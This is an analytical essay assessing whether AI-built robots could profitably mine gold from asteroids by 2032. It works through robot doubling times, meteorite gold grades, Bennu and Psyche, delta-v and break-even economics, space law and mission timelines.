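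The link Aschenbrenner's forecast needs most, from AI research to better robots, has some direct support. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to a robot dog without human help. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team at every task the teams had completed. The people were Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics, so an experienced engineer would have narrowed the gap. Nvidia has gone further with ENPIRE, software that lets physical robots run a cycle of experiments autonomously. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Even a perfect version would have to wait for robot arms to move and objects to fall, so it couldn't speed up the way writing code has.

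Past forecasts of household robots were too optimistic, which is a reason for caution. According to *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister promised in 2005 that every household would have a robot by 2020. A model that does well in text can also fail when it controls a robot. In the paper's experiments, Claude models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Still, the earlier forecasters had no machine that could do what Fable 5.2 does, so their errors are stronger evidence that the date is hard to predict than that the robots won't come.

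### Robots that build robots

Transforming industry would take many robots, so the physical stage depends on robots building more robots. The research group Forethought makes a detailed case for this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The group expects AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully autonomous robot factories would follow, and Forethought estimates that these could double in number about once a year with current physical technology, and faster as the technology improves.

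A simple formula shows what such a doubling time implies:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the initial number of robots, t is the elapsed time, and T is the doubling time. Amazon has already deployed more than a million robots, but most have little autonomy, so this estimate assumes the world has 100,000 robots capable of general factory work when the physical stage begins. That is generous for 2028, so the table also shows the results if the world doesn't have that many until 2030.

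| Doubling time | Robots at the start of 2032, if growth begins in 2028 | Robots at the start of 2032, if growth begins in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.6 billion | 25.6 million |
| 6 months | 25.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 1 year | 1.6 million | 400,000 |
| 2 years | 400,000 | 200,000 |

The doubling time matters far more than the size of the first fleet. Starting with ten times as many robots gives ten times as many in 2032. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so cutting it from a year to six months turns a 16-fold increase over four years into a 256-fold one. At three months, there would be almost as many robots as people. At Forethought's initial estimate of a year, there would be 1.6 million robots, not many more than Amazon has now, though they would be much more capable.

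Doubling times could also shrink. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the fleet would reach about 15 million by 2032. This assumption implies an infinite number of robots after five years, so it can't hold for long. At some point the factories would run short of copper, electricity or space.

The doubling time also depends on what share of the robots build other robots. Suppose each robot works 7,300 hours a year, or 20 hours a day, and that building another one, including its share of the factory, takes 5,000 hours of robot labour. If half the fleet builds robots, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 × 7,300 / 5,000 = 73% a year and doubles in about 11 months. If only a tenth does, the doubling time is nearly five years, even before any robots wear out. Aschenbrenner expects the first robots to pour concrete for data centres, which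 would leave fewer to build more robots. Human workers could do that job for a while, as they do in robot factories today.

A mining company might need only a few hundred robots for an early mission, not millions, and even the slowest row of the table reaches that number. The size of the fleet matters more for the cost of mining than for its starting date, because cheap gold from space would require cheap rockets and equipment, and much of industry would have to grow to provide them. The starting date depends more on when a robot can work for years without a technician, and tests in which robots stack bowls for a few minutes offer little evidence about that.

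## How much gold asteroids contain

Even robots that could work for years without a technician would have no reason to mine an asteroid that contained too little gold. Miners call the concentration of metal in rock its grade. For gold, they usually give it in grams per tonne, or parts per million. Common asteroid rock has a grade of about 0.15 grams per tonne, roughly 100 times that of the Earth's upper crust. But gold miners look for ore, the unusual rock that contains enough metal to mine at a profit, and most gold ore is far richer than common asteroid rock.

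### Why the Earth's crust has so little gold

Gold dissolves much more readily in molten iron than in molten rock. When the young Earth melted, its iron sank to the centre because it was denser than the rock, taking most of the gold with it. This is why gold and platinum are rare at the surface, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Metal meteorites*. The core holds enormous amounts of useful metal but is far too deep and hot to mine (Payré, 2023, *NASA's robotic prospectors are helping scientists understand what asteroids are made of*).

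Many asteroids never melted. They were small and porous, so they lost their heat before the iron could sink, and the metal is still scattered through the rock in grains. Gold is therefore about as concentrated at the surface of one of these asteroids as in the middle. Other small bodies did melt and form iron cores, and collisions later broke some of them apart. A surviving piece of such a core would resemble Earth's core more closely than anything else a spacecraft could land on.

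On Earth, however, hot water moving through cracks in the crust dissolves traces of gold from a large volume of rock and deposits them in narrow veins. A vein with 10 grams of gold per tonne has more than 6,000 times the concentration of the average upper crust. Rivers wear down some of these veins and collect the heavy grains of gold in gravel. Most asteroids were too small, too cold or too dry for anything similar to happen on a large scale.

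### What meteorites reveal about asteroids

Most meteorites are pieces of asteroids, so chemists can measure the gold in asteroid rock by analyzing meteorites. Astronomers classify asteroids by the sunlight they reflect. Carbonaceous asteroids are dark and rich in carbon, and many have water in their minerals. Stony asteroids consist mainly of silicate minerals with some grains of iron and nickel. Metallic asteroids, also called M-type, are the least common of the three, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and contain the most iron and nickel.

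Meteorites from bodies that never melted are called chondrites. Carbonaceous chondrites come from carbonaceous asteroids and ordinary chondrites from stony ones. Enstatite chondrites, which are rarer, may come partly from asteroids that astronomers classify as metallic. Iron meteorites are mostly fragments of the cores of bodies that melted.

Space missions have confirmed some of these matches. Grains that a Japanese probe brought back from the stony asteroid Itokawa resemble ordinary chondrites. In *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids*, Trigo-Rodríguez, Grèbol-Tomàs and colleagues (2025) explain that samples from the carbonaceous asteroids Ryugu and Bennu resemble a group called CI. But the Earth's atmosphere destroys fragile rocks, so strong meteorites are overrepresented in museums, and some kinds of asteroid may be missing altogether.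 This hardly affects the gold estimate for common asteroids, because all chondrites have similar grades. It is a bigger problem for metallic asteroids, which should have the most gold and from which no probe has returned a sample.

### Asteroid grades and mine grades

The chondrite figures in the table below come from *Relative Atomic Solar System Abundances, Mass Fractions, and Atomic Masses* (Lodders 2021), which averages several hundred published analyses. The figures for iron meteorites and mines are rounded more heavily because their gold content varies a great deal.

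| Material | Gold, grams per tonne | Rock containing 1 kg of gold, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonaceous chondrites | 0.12–0.19 | 5,400–8,300 |
| Ordinary chondrites | 0.14–0.22 | 4,500–7,100 |
| Enstatite chondrites | 0.26–0.34 | 2,900–3,800 |
| Iron meteorites | roughly 0.1–3, often near 1 | often near 1,000 |
| Ore from large open-pit gold mines | roughly 0.5–2 | 500–2,000 |
| Ore from underground gold mines | roughly 3–10, sometimes more | 100–330 |

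An asteroid made of the same metal as a typical iron meteorite would contain about as much gold per tonne as the ore in an ordinary open-pit mine. Every kind of chondrite contains less. In chondrites, gold content rises with iron content. The three groups of ordinary chondrites contain about 27%, 22% and 20% iron, and 0.22, 0.16 and 0.14 grams of gold per tonne, respectively.

A miner could use a magnet to separate the metal from the crushed rock. Trigo-Rodríguez and colleagues cite a figure of about 16% metallic iron by weight for the most iron-rich ordinary chondrites. If nearly all the gold is in that metal, the concentrate would contain 0.22 / 0.16 ≈ 1.4 grams of gold per tonne. That is in the range of open-pit ore, but the robots would have to dig and crush more than six tonnes of rock for each tonne of concentrate.

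Cannon, Gialich and Acain (2023) made the most thorough comparison of asteroids with mines on Earth, in *Precious and structural metals on asteroids*. For each of 83 elements, they compared the highest concentration in any likely asteroid material with the concentration in good ore on Earth. Only 11 elements came close to the terrestrial ore or exceeded it, including iron, nickel, cobalt and the platinum-group metals (platinum, palladium, rhodium, iridium, ruthenium and osmium). Gold fell just short, and they called it marginal and left it out of the rest of their analysis.

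This is strong evidence against mining asteroids for gold, partly because the comparison used the best meteorite for each element, and a mining company couldn't count on finding an asteroid to match. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge also paid for the research, and two of the three researchers worked there, so they had good reason to include gold if the data had supported it.

Older estimates of the gold in asteroids were higher. Cannon and colleagues trace many of them to a 1994 paper by the planetary scientist Jeffrey Kargel, who had measurements of iridium and assumed that gold and the other precious metals accompany it in the same proportions as in primitive meteorites. CI chondrites have about 0.31 grams of gold per gram of iridium. At that ratio, the iron meteorites richest in iridium, with about 50 grams per tonne, would have more than 15 grams of gold per tonne, as much as an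 excellent underground mine. In measured samples, the pieces with the most iridium tend to have little gold, because as a molten core freezes, the iridium goes into the first metal to solidify while much of the gold stays in the liquid.

### The copper group's report

In late 2026, the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental organisation that collects copper market statistics, similarly found that most metals are more concentrated in ore on Earth than on asteroids. Platinum-group metals are again among the few exceptions. Colliander (2026) reports this in *Asteroider värda biljoner?*, a Swedish article based on Mining.com's account of the group's report.

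The group also estimated that the world's supply of selected metals from 2026 to 2040 will be worth $35.1 trillion, including $6.4 trillion for gold and $392 billion for platinum-group metals. A company that could mine gold cheaply in space would therefore have a much larger market, by a factor of about 16, than one that brought back platinum-group metals, but those metals are much easier to find in high concentrations on asteroids.

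Mario Stifano, who runs the mining company Galantas Gold, told Mining.com that finding gold is only the beginning, and compared asteroids to the oceans, which hold a great deal of gold that is too dilute to be worth extracting. He is right that the total amount is of very little use to a miner, but his comparison understates how concentrated the gold in asteroids is. Seawater contains about one gram of gold in 100 million tonnes, so even a chondrite with little gold has more than ten million times the concentration.

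Low-grade rock on Earth is a better comparison, and a less favorable one for Aschenbrenner's forecast. Gold mines routinely discard rock containing 0.1 or 0.2 grams of gold per tonne, about the same concentration as Bennu. Miners have already dug up this waste and left it in heaps, so robots cheap enough to make such poor rock profitable would be used there before they were used to mine chondrite in space. Only a metallic asteroid clearly contains more gold per tonne than the heaps.

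### Bennu and a year of mine output

Bennu is about 490 metres wide and has a mass of about 73 million tonnes. To find how much gold it holds, multiply the mass by the grade:

73,000,000 tonnes × 0.15 grams per tonne ≈ 11,000,000 grams = 11 tonnes

Bennu's gold would be worth $1.4 billion at July's price of about $129 million a tonne. The uncertainty Lodders gives for CI chondrites would put the amount between 9 and 12.5 tonnes. The world's mines produce about 3,600 tonnes a year, or nearly 10 tonnes a day, so recovering all of Bennu's gold would add about one day's supply.

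Matching a full year of mine output would take 3,600 / 11, or about 330 asteroids like Bennu. The same calculation in tonnes of rock is:

3,600,000,000 grams / 0.15 grams per tonne = 24 billion tonnes

If metallic rock contains 1 gram of gold per tonne, robots would have to process 3.6 billion tonnes of it a year to double the supply of newly mined gold. That is one and a half times the world's annual production of iron ore, which Cannon and colleagues put at about 2.4 billion tonnes. For chondrite, the amount would be ten times iron ore production. These are minimum amounts, because real equipment would lose some of the gold.

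EBSCO estimates that a metallic asteroid about a kilometre wide would weigh about 2 billion tons. At 1 gram of gold per tonne, it would contain roughly 2,000 tonnes of gold, which is what the world's mines produce in about seven months.

Asteroids contain plenty of gold in total. Those that come near the Earth have a combined volume of about 5 trillion cubic metres, according to Cannon and colleagues. If they average two tonnes per cubic metre and 0.15 grams of gold per tonne, they hold about 1.5 million tonnes of gold, enough to replace the output of the world's mines for about 400 years. The main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, has more than 100,000 times their volume. Advocates of space mining often start from totals like these. Wood-Osterwald (2026), in *The surprising case for space mining*, notes that most materials on Earth are vastly more abundant elsewhere in the solar system,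 and thinks mining there could plausibly begin within five to ten years. But the total doesn't determine what a kilogram costs to extract. A miner on Bennu would still have to process 6,700 tonnes of rock for each kilogram, however many other asteroids there are.

### Psyche and the quintillion-dollar price tag

People have put optimistic prices on asteroids for decades. In 1962 the US vice president, Lyndon Johnson, looked forward to bringing home an asteroid containing billions of dollars' worth of metals, according to Russell and Mokal (2024). By 1997 the planetary scientist John Lewis had valued a single small asteroid at $20 trillion. The best-known figure today is $10 quintillion, or $10 million trillion, for Psyche, a 222-kilometre-wide asteroid in the main belt.

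The $10 quintillion figure goes back to a 2017 interview with Lindy Elkins-Tanton, the scientist who leads NASA's mission to Psyche. She was estimating the value of the asteroid's iron, not its gold, and she presented the idea of selling it as wild speculation. Psyche's mass is about 23 quadrillion tonnes, so the figure works out at about $430 a tonne, a plausible price for iron or cheap steel. The calculation also treats the whole asteroid as metal, whereas Colliander reports that metal probably makes up between 30% and 60% of its volume.

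The more serious mistake is to multiply such a quantity by today's price. A market price is what buyers pay for the amounts now on sale, and they wouldn't pay the same for millions of times as much. Fernando Acosta, the copper group's head of economics and environment, makes this objection in the report. His group's estimate of $35.1 trillion in sales over 15 years comes to $2.3 trillion a year. At that rate, the world would need more than four million years to buy $10 quintillion worth of metal.

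The same method gives even stranger results for gold. If half of Psyche's mass is metal with 1 gram of gold per tonne, the asteroid contains more than 11 billion tonnes of gold, over a tonne for every person alive. At July's price of $129 million a tonne, an equal share would be worth more than $100 million, but nobody would pay that price if everyone already had a tonne. The calculation also leaves out the cost of extracting the metal and bringing it back, which could exceed what it sells for.

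NASA launched its Psyche probe in October 2023, and it should reach the asteroid Psyche in mid-2029, according to *Metals from asteroids* (Sarfo, 2023). From orbit, its cameras will map the surface and a magnetometer will look for a magnetic field left over from a molten core. A third instrument will measure how much iron, nickel, silicon and other common elements the surface contains by detecting the gamma rays and neutrons coming from it. Engineers will track small changes in the probe's speed to measure the asteroid's gravity and work out how its mass is distributed.

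None of these instruments can detect gold at one part per million, but the mission should help settle whether a large "metallic" asteroid is really an exposed core or a mixture of metal and rock. The estimate of 1 gram of gold per tonne assumes solid metal, so the grade would be about half as high in an asteroid that was half rock by weight. Cannon and colleagues warn that asteroids of pure metal may not exist. Psyche is about half as dense as solid iron, which suggests that it contains a lot of rock or empty space. The first detailed results will arrive only a few years before the early 2030s, when mining becomes possible in the letter's scenario.

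### The best case for asteroid ore

A more optimistic estimate would use a rare metal-rich asteroid close to the Earth instead of Bennu. The leading candidate is 1986 DA, which may contain 903,000 tonnes of platinum, according to a 2021 paper cited by S&P Global. Ordinary chondrites have roughly one gram of gold for every seven grams of platinum. If 1986 DA has the same ratio, it holds about 130,000 tonnes of gold, or 36 years of mine output. The ratio varies from one piece of a frozen core to another, so this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several, though even a tenth of it would be a very large deposit.

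Asteroids also have no overburden, the soil and barren rock that miners on Earth have to remove to reach the ore. If an open-pit mine moves three tonnes of waste for each tonne of ore, and that ore contains 1 gram of gold per tonne, the mine gets only 0.25 grams for each tonne it digs, slightly more than the 0.22 grams in a tonne of iron-rich ordinary chondrite. The mine still has an advantage in crushing and chemical treatment, because it processes only the ore. Many small asteroids are loose piles of rubble, and their weak rock might take little energy to crush, though nobody knows whether this is true of metallic ones.

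The most promising argument for the forecast is that gold could be a by-product of mining other metals. AstroForge says it is targeting platinum-group metals, and the meteorite data support that choice. The median iron meteorite in the sample that Cannon and colleagues analysed has about 41 grams of these metals per tonne, compared with about 4 in the median deposit on Earth. If sales of these metals covered the cost of the mission, gold sales would only have to cover the cost of separating the gold and bringing it to Earth. Companies could then sell gold from rock that nobody would mine for gold alone, as many copper mines on Earth already do.

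The weakness of this plan is how little gold it would yield. S&P Global reports that the platinum in 1986 DA would last more than 5,000 years at the 2022 rate of production, which implies that the world produces no more than about 180 tonnes a year. At seven grams of platinum per gram of gold, a company that matched the world's platinum output would bring back about 25 tonnes of gold, less than 1% of what gold mines produce. To match the gold mines, it would have to bring back about 25,000 tonnes of platinum a year, or 140 times the world's current output. Platinum would become cheap long before gold did, and gold sales would then have to cover most of the cost of mining.

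## What it takes to mine an asteroid and bring the gold back

To sell asteroid gold, a company has to find a suitable asteroid, fly there, hold on to it, dig, separate the gold and land it on Earth. No company has yet extracted a resource in space, according to Guerra's *The Space Gold Rush*. Space agencies have come closer, with probes that touched asteroids and brought back small amounts of rock.

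| Mission | Asteroid | Months out | Months there | Months back | Rock returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayabusa2 (Japan) | Ryugu | 43 | 17 | 13 | 5.4 grams |
| OSIRIS-REx (US) | Bennu | 27 | 29 | 28 | 121.6 grams |
| Tianwen-2 (China) | Kamoʻoalewa | 14 | 9 (planned) | 8 (planned) | due by the end of 2027 |

The Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 landed twice on the asteroid Ryugu, once within 60 centimetres of its target, and blasted a crater in it, according to Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2020). Its team had hoped for at least 0.1 grams of material and got about 5.4 grams, reports the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The largest asteroid sample ever collected in space is the 121.6 grams from OSIRIS-REx, according to NASA (2024).

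The OSIRIS-REx mission cost $1.02 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *Cost of OSIRIS-REx*. If Bennu's rock has the usual gold grade, the sample the mission brought back contains about 18 millionths of a gram of gold, worth about a fifth of a cent. NASA was paying for science, so the mission's cost is a poor guide to the cost of mining. But at that grade, a miner on Bennu would have to process about 55 million times as much rock as the mission returned to get a kilogram of gold.

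Probes can already land on a small, spinning asteroid without a human pilot. China's Tianwen-2 collected its first sample from the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa on 5 December 2026. From 30 metres up, it steered itself to match the asteroid's rotation, descended, gathered material with brushes and jets of gas, and took off again, according to Xinhua's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026). Kamoʻoalewa turns about once every 28 minutes (GeekRadar's *Tianwen-2 collects its first sample from the asteroid* (2026)) and is the smallest body that any probe has sampled.

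### Surveying

Neither telescopes nor instruments in orbit can measure how much gold an asteroid contains, so a mining company would first have to send a scouting spacecraft, probably one that can analyse the rock up close.

The OSIRIS-REx team planned to study Bennu for almost two years before touching it. *OSIRIS-REx* (2017), a paper on the mission's design, describes maps of where the probe could safely go, where it could pick up enough material and where the science would be most valuable. The team would use them to choose up to 12 sites, then narrow the list to two. Bennu turned out to be much rockier than telescope observations had led the team to expect, and no area met the original safety criteria, according to The Planetary Society's *OSIRIS-REx, NASA's sample return mission to asteroid Bennu*.

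Better AI could shorten this stage a great deal. The plan included passes 225 metres above the candidate sites, with two weeks in orbit between passes while people studied the data and designed the next manoeuvre. Capable onboard software might do this work in minutes. It also wouldn't have to wait for instructions, which take nearly 17 minutes to travel 300 million kilometres. ExLabs, which plans to launch a private mission to the asteroid Apophis in April 2028, has already chosen autonomous software to pilot the spacecraft because of the communication delay (The Debrief's *A mission that pushes the boundaries of commercial space* (2026)).

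### AstroForge's missions

AstroForge has flown two missions since its founding in January 2022, and neither achieved its main aim. In April 2023 it put a small satellite called Brokkr-1 into Earth orbit but couldn't activate the refining equipment on board. In February 2025 it launched Odin, a 100-kilogram probe meant to fly past a near-Earth asteroid, but lost it after communication problems.

Part of Odin's trouble began before launch. A contractor spent about two years building a spacecraft that AstroForge judged unusable when it arrived, so the company built a replacement in eight and a half months, reports Pflughoeft, a journalist at *Aerospace America*. Odin cost just $3.5 million, according to The Space Review, an online space journal. At that price, AstroForge could lose nearly 300 probes for the cost of one OSIRIS-REx. This is a reasonable approach if its engineers learn from each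 failure and investors remain patient.

The next probe, DeepSpace-2, weighs 200 kilograms and has 2 kilowatts of power. AstroForge first hoped to launch it in early 2026, then by the end of that year, and the headline on its website now gives 2027. The company promises the first private landing on a body beyond the Earth's gravity well in *Our Missions*, but lists a "flyby and imaging mission" in *DEEPSPACE-2*. Flyby pictures might confirm that an asteroid looks metallic, but they won't reveal its grade.

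AstroForge also wants to fly without human controllers. After separating from the rocket, its Autonomy-1 mission is meant to complete its work without any commands from the ground, with an AI system called Solo making the decisions (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Solo will first run on DeepSpace-2 in "shadow mode", making decisions that the spacecraft doesn't act on (Wall, 2026). Autonomy-1 will stay in Earth orbit, so even a complete success would leave asteroid navigation, landing and mining untested. AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, nevertheless expects mining missions before the end of the decade (Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft*).

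### Launch and the journey

Sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit used to cost about $50,000 and now costs less than $2,000, according to Guerra. Starship, SpaceX's fully reusable rocket, could make it much cheaper still. Wood-Osterwald cites an estimate that SpaceX's internal cost could fall to $67 a kilogram, and notes that Elon Musk, who runs the company, ultimately aims for $10. But Starship had not yet entered commercial service in October 2026, and SpaceX will probably charge customers well above its own cost until it has competitors. One possible competitor, Stoke Space, plans to fly its first reusable rocket in early 2027 and a version that can lift 15 tonnes in 2029, according to Starlust's *After raising $1 billion, Stoke Space targets debut launch*.

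Launch is a small share of the cost of deep-space missions today. NASA's mission to Psyche will cost $960.6 million, including $112.7 million (12%) for the launch and $677.1 million for developing the spacecraft (The Planetary Society's *The Cost of NASA's Psyche Mission to a Metallic Asteroid*). Cheaper launches could save more money indirectly than directly, because they would let engineers use heavier, cheaper parts.

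From low orbit, a spacecraft still has to reach the asteroid and come home. Engineers measure the difficulty of a journey by its delta-v, the total change of speed the spacecraft must make. The rocket equation converts delta-v into propellant:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Here m₀ is the mass before the engine fires, m₁ the mass afterwards, Δv the change in speed and vₑ the exhaust speed. A good methane engine has an exhaust speed of about 3.7 kilometres per second (km/s) in space. Because the relationship is exponential, doubling Δv squares the mass ratio, m₀/m₁.

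Bennu is a convenient example because OSIRIS-REx has made the trip. The rocket sent the probe off with 5.4 km/s left over after escaping the Earth's gravity. A ship starting from low orbit could match that with a delta-v of about 4.5 km/s. The mission's design paper gives another 1.4 km/s of delta-v for the probe itself. If 1.1 km/s of this is for the outward journey and 0.3 km/s is for the return, a mining ship needs 5.6 km/s to get there and 0.3 km/s to get back.

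Imagine a ship that weighs 10 tonnes empty, including its heat shield. It carries 20 tonnes of mining equipment, leaves this on the asteroid and returns with one tonne of gold. The calculation starts at the end of the trip:

1. The ship and its gold weigh 11 tonnes when they reach the Earth. They must have weighed 11 × e^(0.3/3.7) = 11.9 tonnes when they left Bennu, so the return takes 0.9 tonnes of propellant.
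2. On arrival at Bennu there was no gold on board, but there was the equipment, so the ship weighed 10 + 20 + 0.9 = 30.9 tonnes.
3. Before leaving low orbit it weighed 30.9 × e^(5.6/3.7) ≈ 140 tonnes, including about 110 tonnes of propellant.

Launching 140 tonnes would cost $280 million at $2,000 a kilogram, more than twice the $129 million the gold would sell for. At $67 a kilogram it would cost about $9 million. If Starship performs as its supporters hope, launch costs would no longer rule out such a trip.

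Bringing back more gold adds little to the cost. Each extra tonne requires 85 kilograms of propellant for the return trip, and carrying that propellant to Bennu adds about 380 kilograms to the mass in low orbit. That comes to less than $800 per kilogram of gold even at today's launch price, so the expensive part is sending the equipment out.

The company has to refine the gold in space, however, because ore would cost too much to bring home. Each kilogram of gold is spread through 1,000 tonnes of asteroid metal. Even at $67 a kilogram, launching the propellant to move that much metal would cost about 200 times what the gold is worth.

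### Holding on and digging

Bennu's gravity is about eight millionths of the Earth's, so a one-tonne robot there would weigh as much as an 8-gram coin does on Earth. If the robot pushed down on a drill with 100 newtons of force, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag of cement on Earth, it would push itself off the surface and within about two seconds be moving too fast to fall back.

Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx avoided this problem by touching the surface for only seconds, but a mining robot would have to stay for months. The closest anyone has come to trying this was in 2014, when the European lander Philae reached a comet. Its harpoons failed to fire, and it bounced for nearly two hours before coming to rest in the shade of a cliff.

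AstroForge has a sensible way to anchor a spacecraft to a metallic asteroid. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?*, describe landing legs with switchable magnets that clamp to the iron. Nobody has tried this on an asteroid, and it depends on finding one with enough exposed metal. On a pile of rubble like Bennu, where a spacecraft's sampling arm sank in about half a metre, a robot might have to wrap cables or a net around the whole asteroid.

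Loose rubble takes little effort to move. Hayabusa2's small copper projectile made a crater more than ten metres wide on Ryugu. Catching the rubble would be difficult, because even a gentle knock can send a stone into space. A robot that can see, feel and adjust its grip would help, and so would AI that can design and test thousands of digging machines in simulation. But a simulation needs accurate data about how the ground behaves, and engineers can reproduce an asteroid's gravity on Earth for only a few seconds at a time, in a drop tower. Even a superintelligent designer would therefore probably still test a digger on an actual asteroid.

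### Separating the gold and landing it

The method Nachtrieb and Smith describe uses powerful lasers to vaporise material from the asteroid's surface and blow it into a collector. The spacecraft then separates the platinum-group metals from the iron and nickel until the product is about 60% pure. AstroForge hoped to test some refining on Brokkr-1, but nobody has yet refined asteroid ore in space.

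Extracting gold with this method would take a lot of energy. Vaporising a kilogram of iron takes about 8 megajoules, so vaporising the 1,000 tonnes that contain a kilogram of gold would take 8 million megajoules. DeepSpace-2's 2 kilowatts could supply that in about 127 years if none were wasted. At the median grade for iron meteorites, a kilogram of platinum-group metals would take about three years.

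Chemical separation is a better method. Carbon monoxide reacts with nickel and, at higher pressure, with iron to form gases that a machine can pump away, leaving the gold in the residue. Refiners on Earth have used the nickel reaction for more than a century. In space, the plant would have to cut up solid metal, hold gas under pressure and recycle nearly all its carbon monoxide for years without a technician. AI could plausibly improve the chemistry faster than any other part of the operation, because most of the experiments can happen in laboratories on Earth.

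Landing the gold is the best-tested step. Capsules from Ryugu and Bennu survived re-entry, and Apollo capsules weighing more than five tonnes returned from the Moon at about 11 km/s. AstroForge plans to use the mining vehicle as the capsule, with a standard heat shield. A tonne of gold would fit in a cube 37 centimetres wide, but the shield would have to be much wider than the cargo to slow so much mass in the thin upper air.

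### The break-even condition

A mine in space makes money only if the full cost of each kilogram of gold delivered is lower than its price. Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018), in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining*, give a formula for profit that reduces to this condition:

k / (f × t × r) < p

The numerator, k, is the cost of each kilogram of equipment, including building, launching and operating it and bringing the gold home. The denominator is how much gold that kilogram produces, which depends on the throughput f (the mass of rock it processes per second), the mining time t in seconds, and the fraction r of the rock that miners recover as gold. The price of gold is p, about $128,600 a kilogram in July 2026.

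Hein and colleagues applied their version to platinum. They assumed that a 150-kilogram spacecraft would mine for 100 days on an asteroid with 10 grams of platinum per tonne. At the spacecraft costs of the time, it would have to process its own mass in asteroid material every three seconds to pay for itself in about five and a half years. They found that this processing rate was the most important technical factor, well ahead of the savings from building many identical spacecraft.

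The table below applies the same condition to gold. The first two rows use the spacecraft costs from the 2018 study. The other two assume the trip to Bennu described above, in which each kilogram of equipment requires 7 kilograms in low orbit. They leave between $500 and $1,000 a kilogram for building and running the machines. None of the rows include development costs.

| Costs | Cost per kilogram of equipment | Mining time | Time to process own mass, metallic asteroid | Time to process own mass, common asteroid |
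|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft built singly, 2018 | $1.1 million | 100 days | 1 second | 0.15 seconds |
| Mass-produced spacecraft, 2018 | $81,000 | 100 days | 14 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Launch at $2,000 per kilogram, cheap equipment | $15,000 | 1 year | 4.5 minutes | 41 seconds |
| Launch at $67 per kilogram, cheap equipment | $1,000 | 5 years | 5.6 hours | 51 minutes |

The first two rows are absurd for any machine that has to dig and refine, but the last is not. A large crusher on Earth can crush its own weight in rock within minutes, so 5.6 hours leaves a lot of time for the equipment's other work. If robots build the machines cheaply, Starship launches them cheaply and they run for five years, mining gold from a metallic asteroid could in principle break even.

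Even if those demanding assumptions were met, lasers would fail. To vaporise its own mass in metal every 5.6 hours, each kilogram of equipment would need about 400 watts. Spacecraft solar panels supply roughly 100 to 150 watts per kilogram near Earth, so even a mine made entirely of solar panels couldn't produce enough power.

Interest and failed missions further increase the revenue a company needs to break even. If it pays for its equipment five years before it sells the gold, an interest rate of 10% multiplies the cost by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. The higher real interest rates that Aschenbrenner predicts elsewhere in the letter would increase this multiple. If half the missions fail, the successful ones have to bring back twice as much gold. An earlier study that Hein and colleagues cite concluded that a mine on 1986 DA, the metal-rich asteroid near the Earth, would be too risky to succeed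 commercially.

### The case for mining within ten years

Wood-Osterwald forecasts space mining within five to ten years, based on cheaper launches, bigger rockets and a growing number of uses for materials in space. But according to the article, it "still seems unlikely" that materials from space can compete on cost with those extracted on Earth. The forecast could therefore come true while gold mines on Earth continue as before.

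Water is the more promising product, since astronauts can drink it and engineers can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket propellant. Hein and colleagues assumed that water makes up 5% of the rock on a carbonaceous asteroid. A spacecraft would then need to process its own mass in rock only every 72 minutes, compared with every three seconds for platinum. The start-up Karman+ plans to launch its first mission in search of water as soon as 2027, according to The Space Review.

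Cheap launches make it easier to start mining asteroids for water but harder to profit from it, because they also make it cheaper to send water from Earth. The 2018 study assumed that customers in space would pay $20,000 for a kilogram of water. A rocket can now bring a kilogram from Earth to low orbit for less than a tenth of that, though deliveries farther out cost more. Guerra adds that there isn't yet a large market for materials in space. Gold has plenty of buyers, but they are all on Earth, where ordinary mines can supply them.

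Mining analysts tend to expect a longer wait. *Mining's next boom is off the map* (Els, 2026) summarises a forecast to 2050 by the research firm BMI. BMI expects miners to move into the Arctic and the deep sea, and only "eventually" beyond the Earth's orbit.

### Who would own the gold

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming an asteroid as territory and requires them to supervise their companies in space. It doesn't cover who owns material that a company has removed. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own and sell the asteroid resources they obtain, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Some lawyers object that a country can't grant rights to something it isn't allowed to own. Defenders of these laws usually reply that a fishing crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the high seas. An American company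 could probably sell its gold at home, but it couldn't own the asteroid or easily stop a competitor from landing next to it.

### Working back from 2032

Suppose the first large shipment of gold must land in December 2032. The company first sends a scout, which takes three months to measure the grade. Then it sends a pilot mine, which runs for six months and radios back the results. Finally, it sends the full mine, which works for a year. The table shows the latest possible dates if each journey is as quick as Tianwen-2's or as slow as OSIRIS-REx's.

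| Step | Tianwen-2's travel times | OSIRIS-REx's travel times |
|---|---|---|
| Scout launches | January 2027 | February 2022 |
| Pilot mine launches | June 2028 | August 2024 |
| Full mine launches | February 2030 | May 2027 |
| Gold leaves the asteroid | April 2032 | August 2030 |
| Gold lands | December 2032 | December 2032 |

On the slower schedule, the company is already almost five years late. On the faster one, the scout has to launch next month, and each later spacecraft must be ready to go as soon as the one before it finishes its work. DeepSpace-2 is the only probe on AstroForge's schedule that might fly near an asteroid in 2027, and it might only take pictures.

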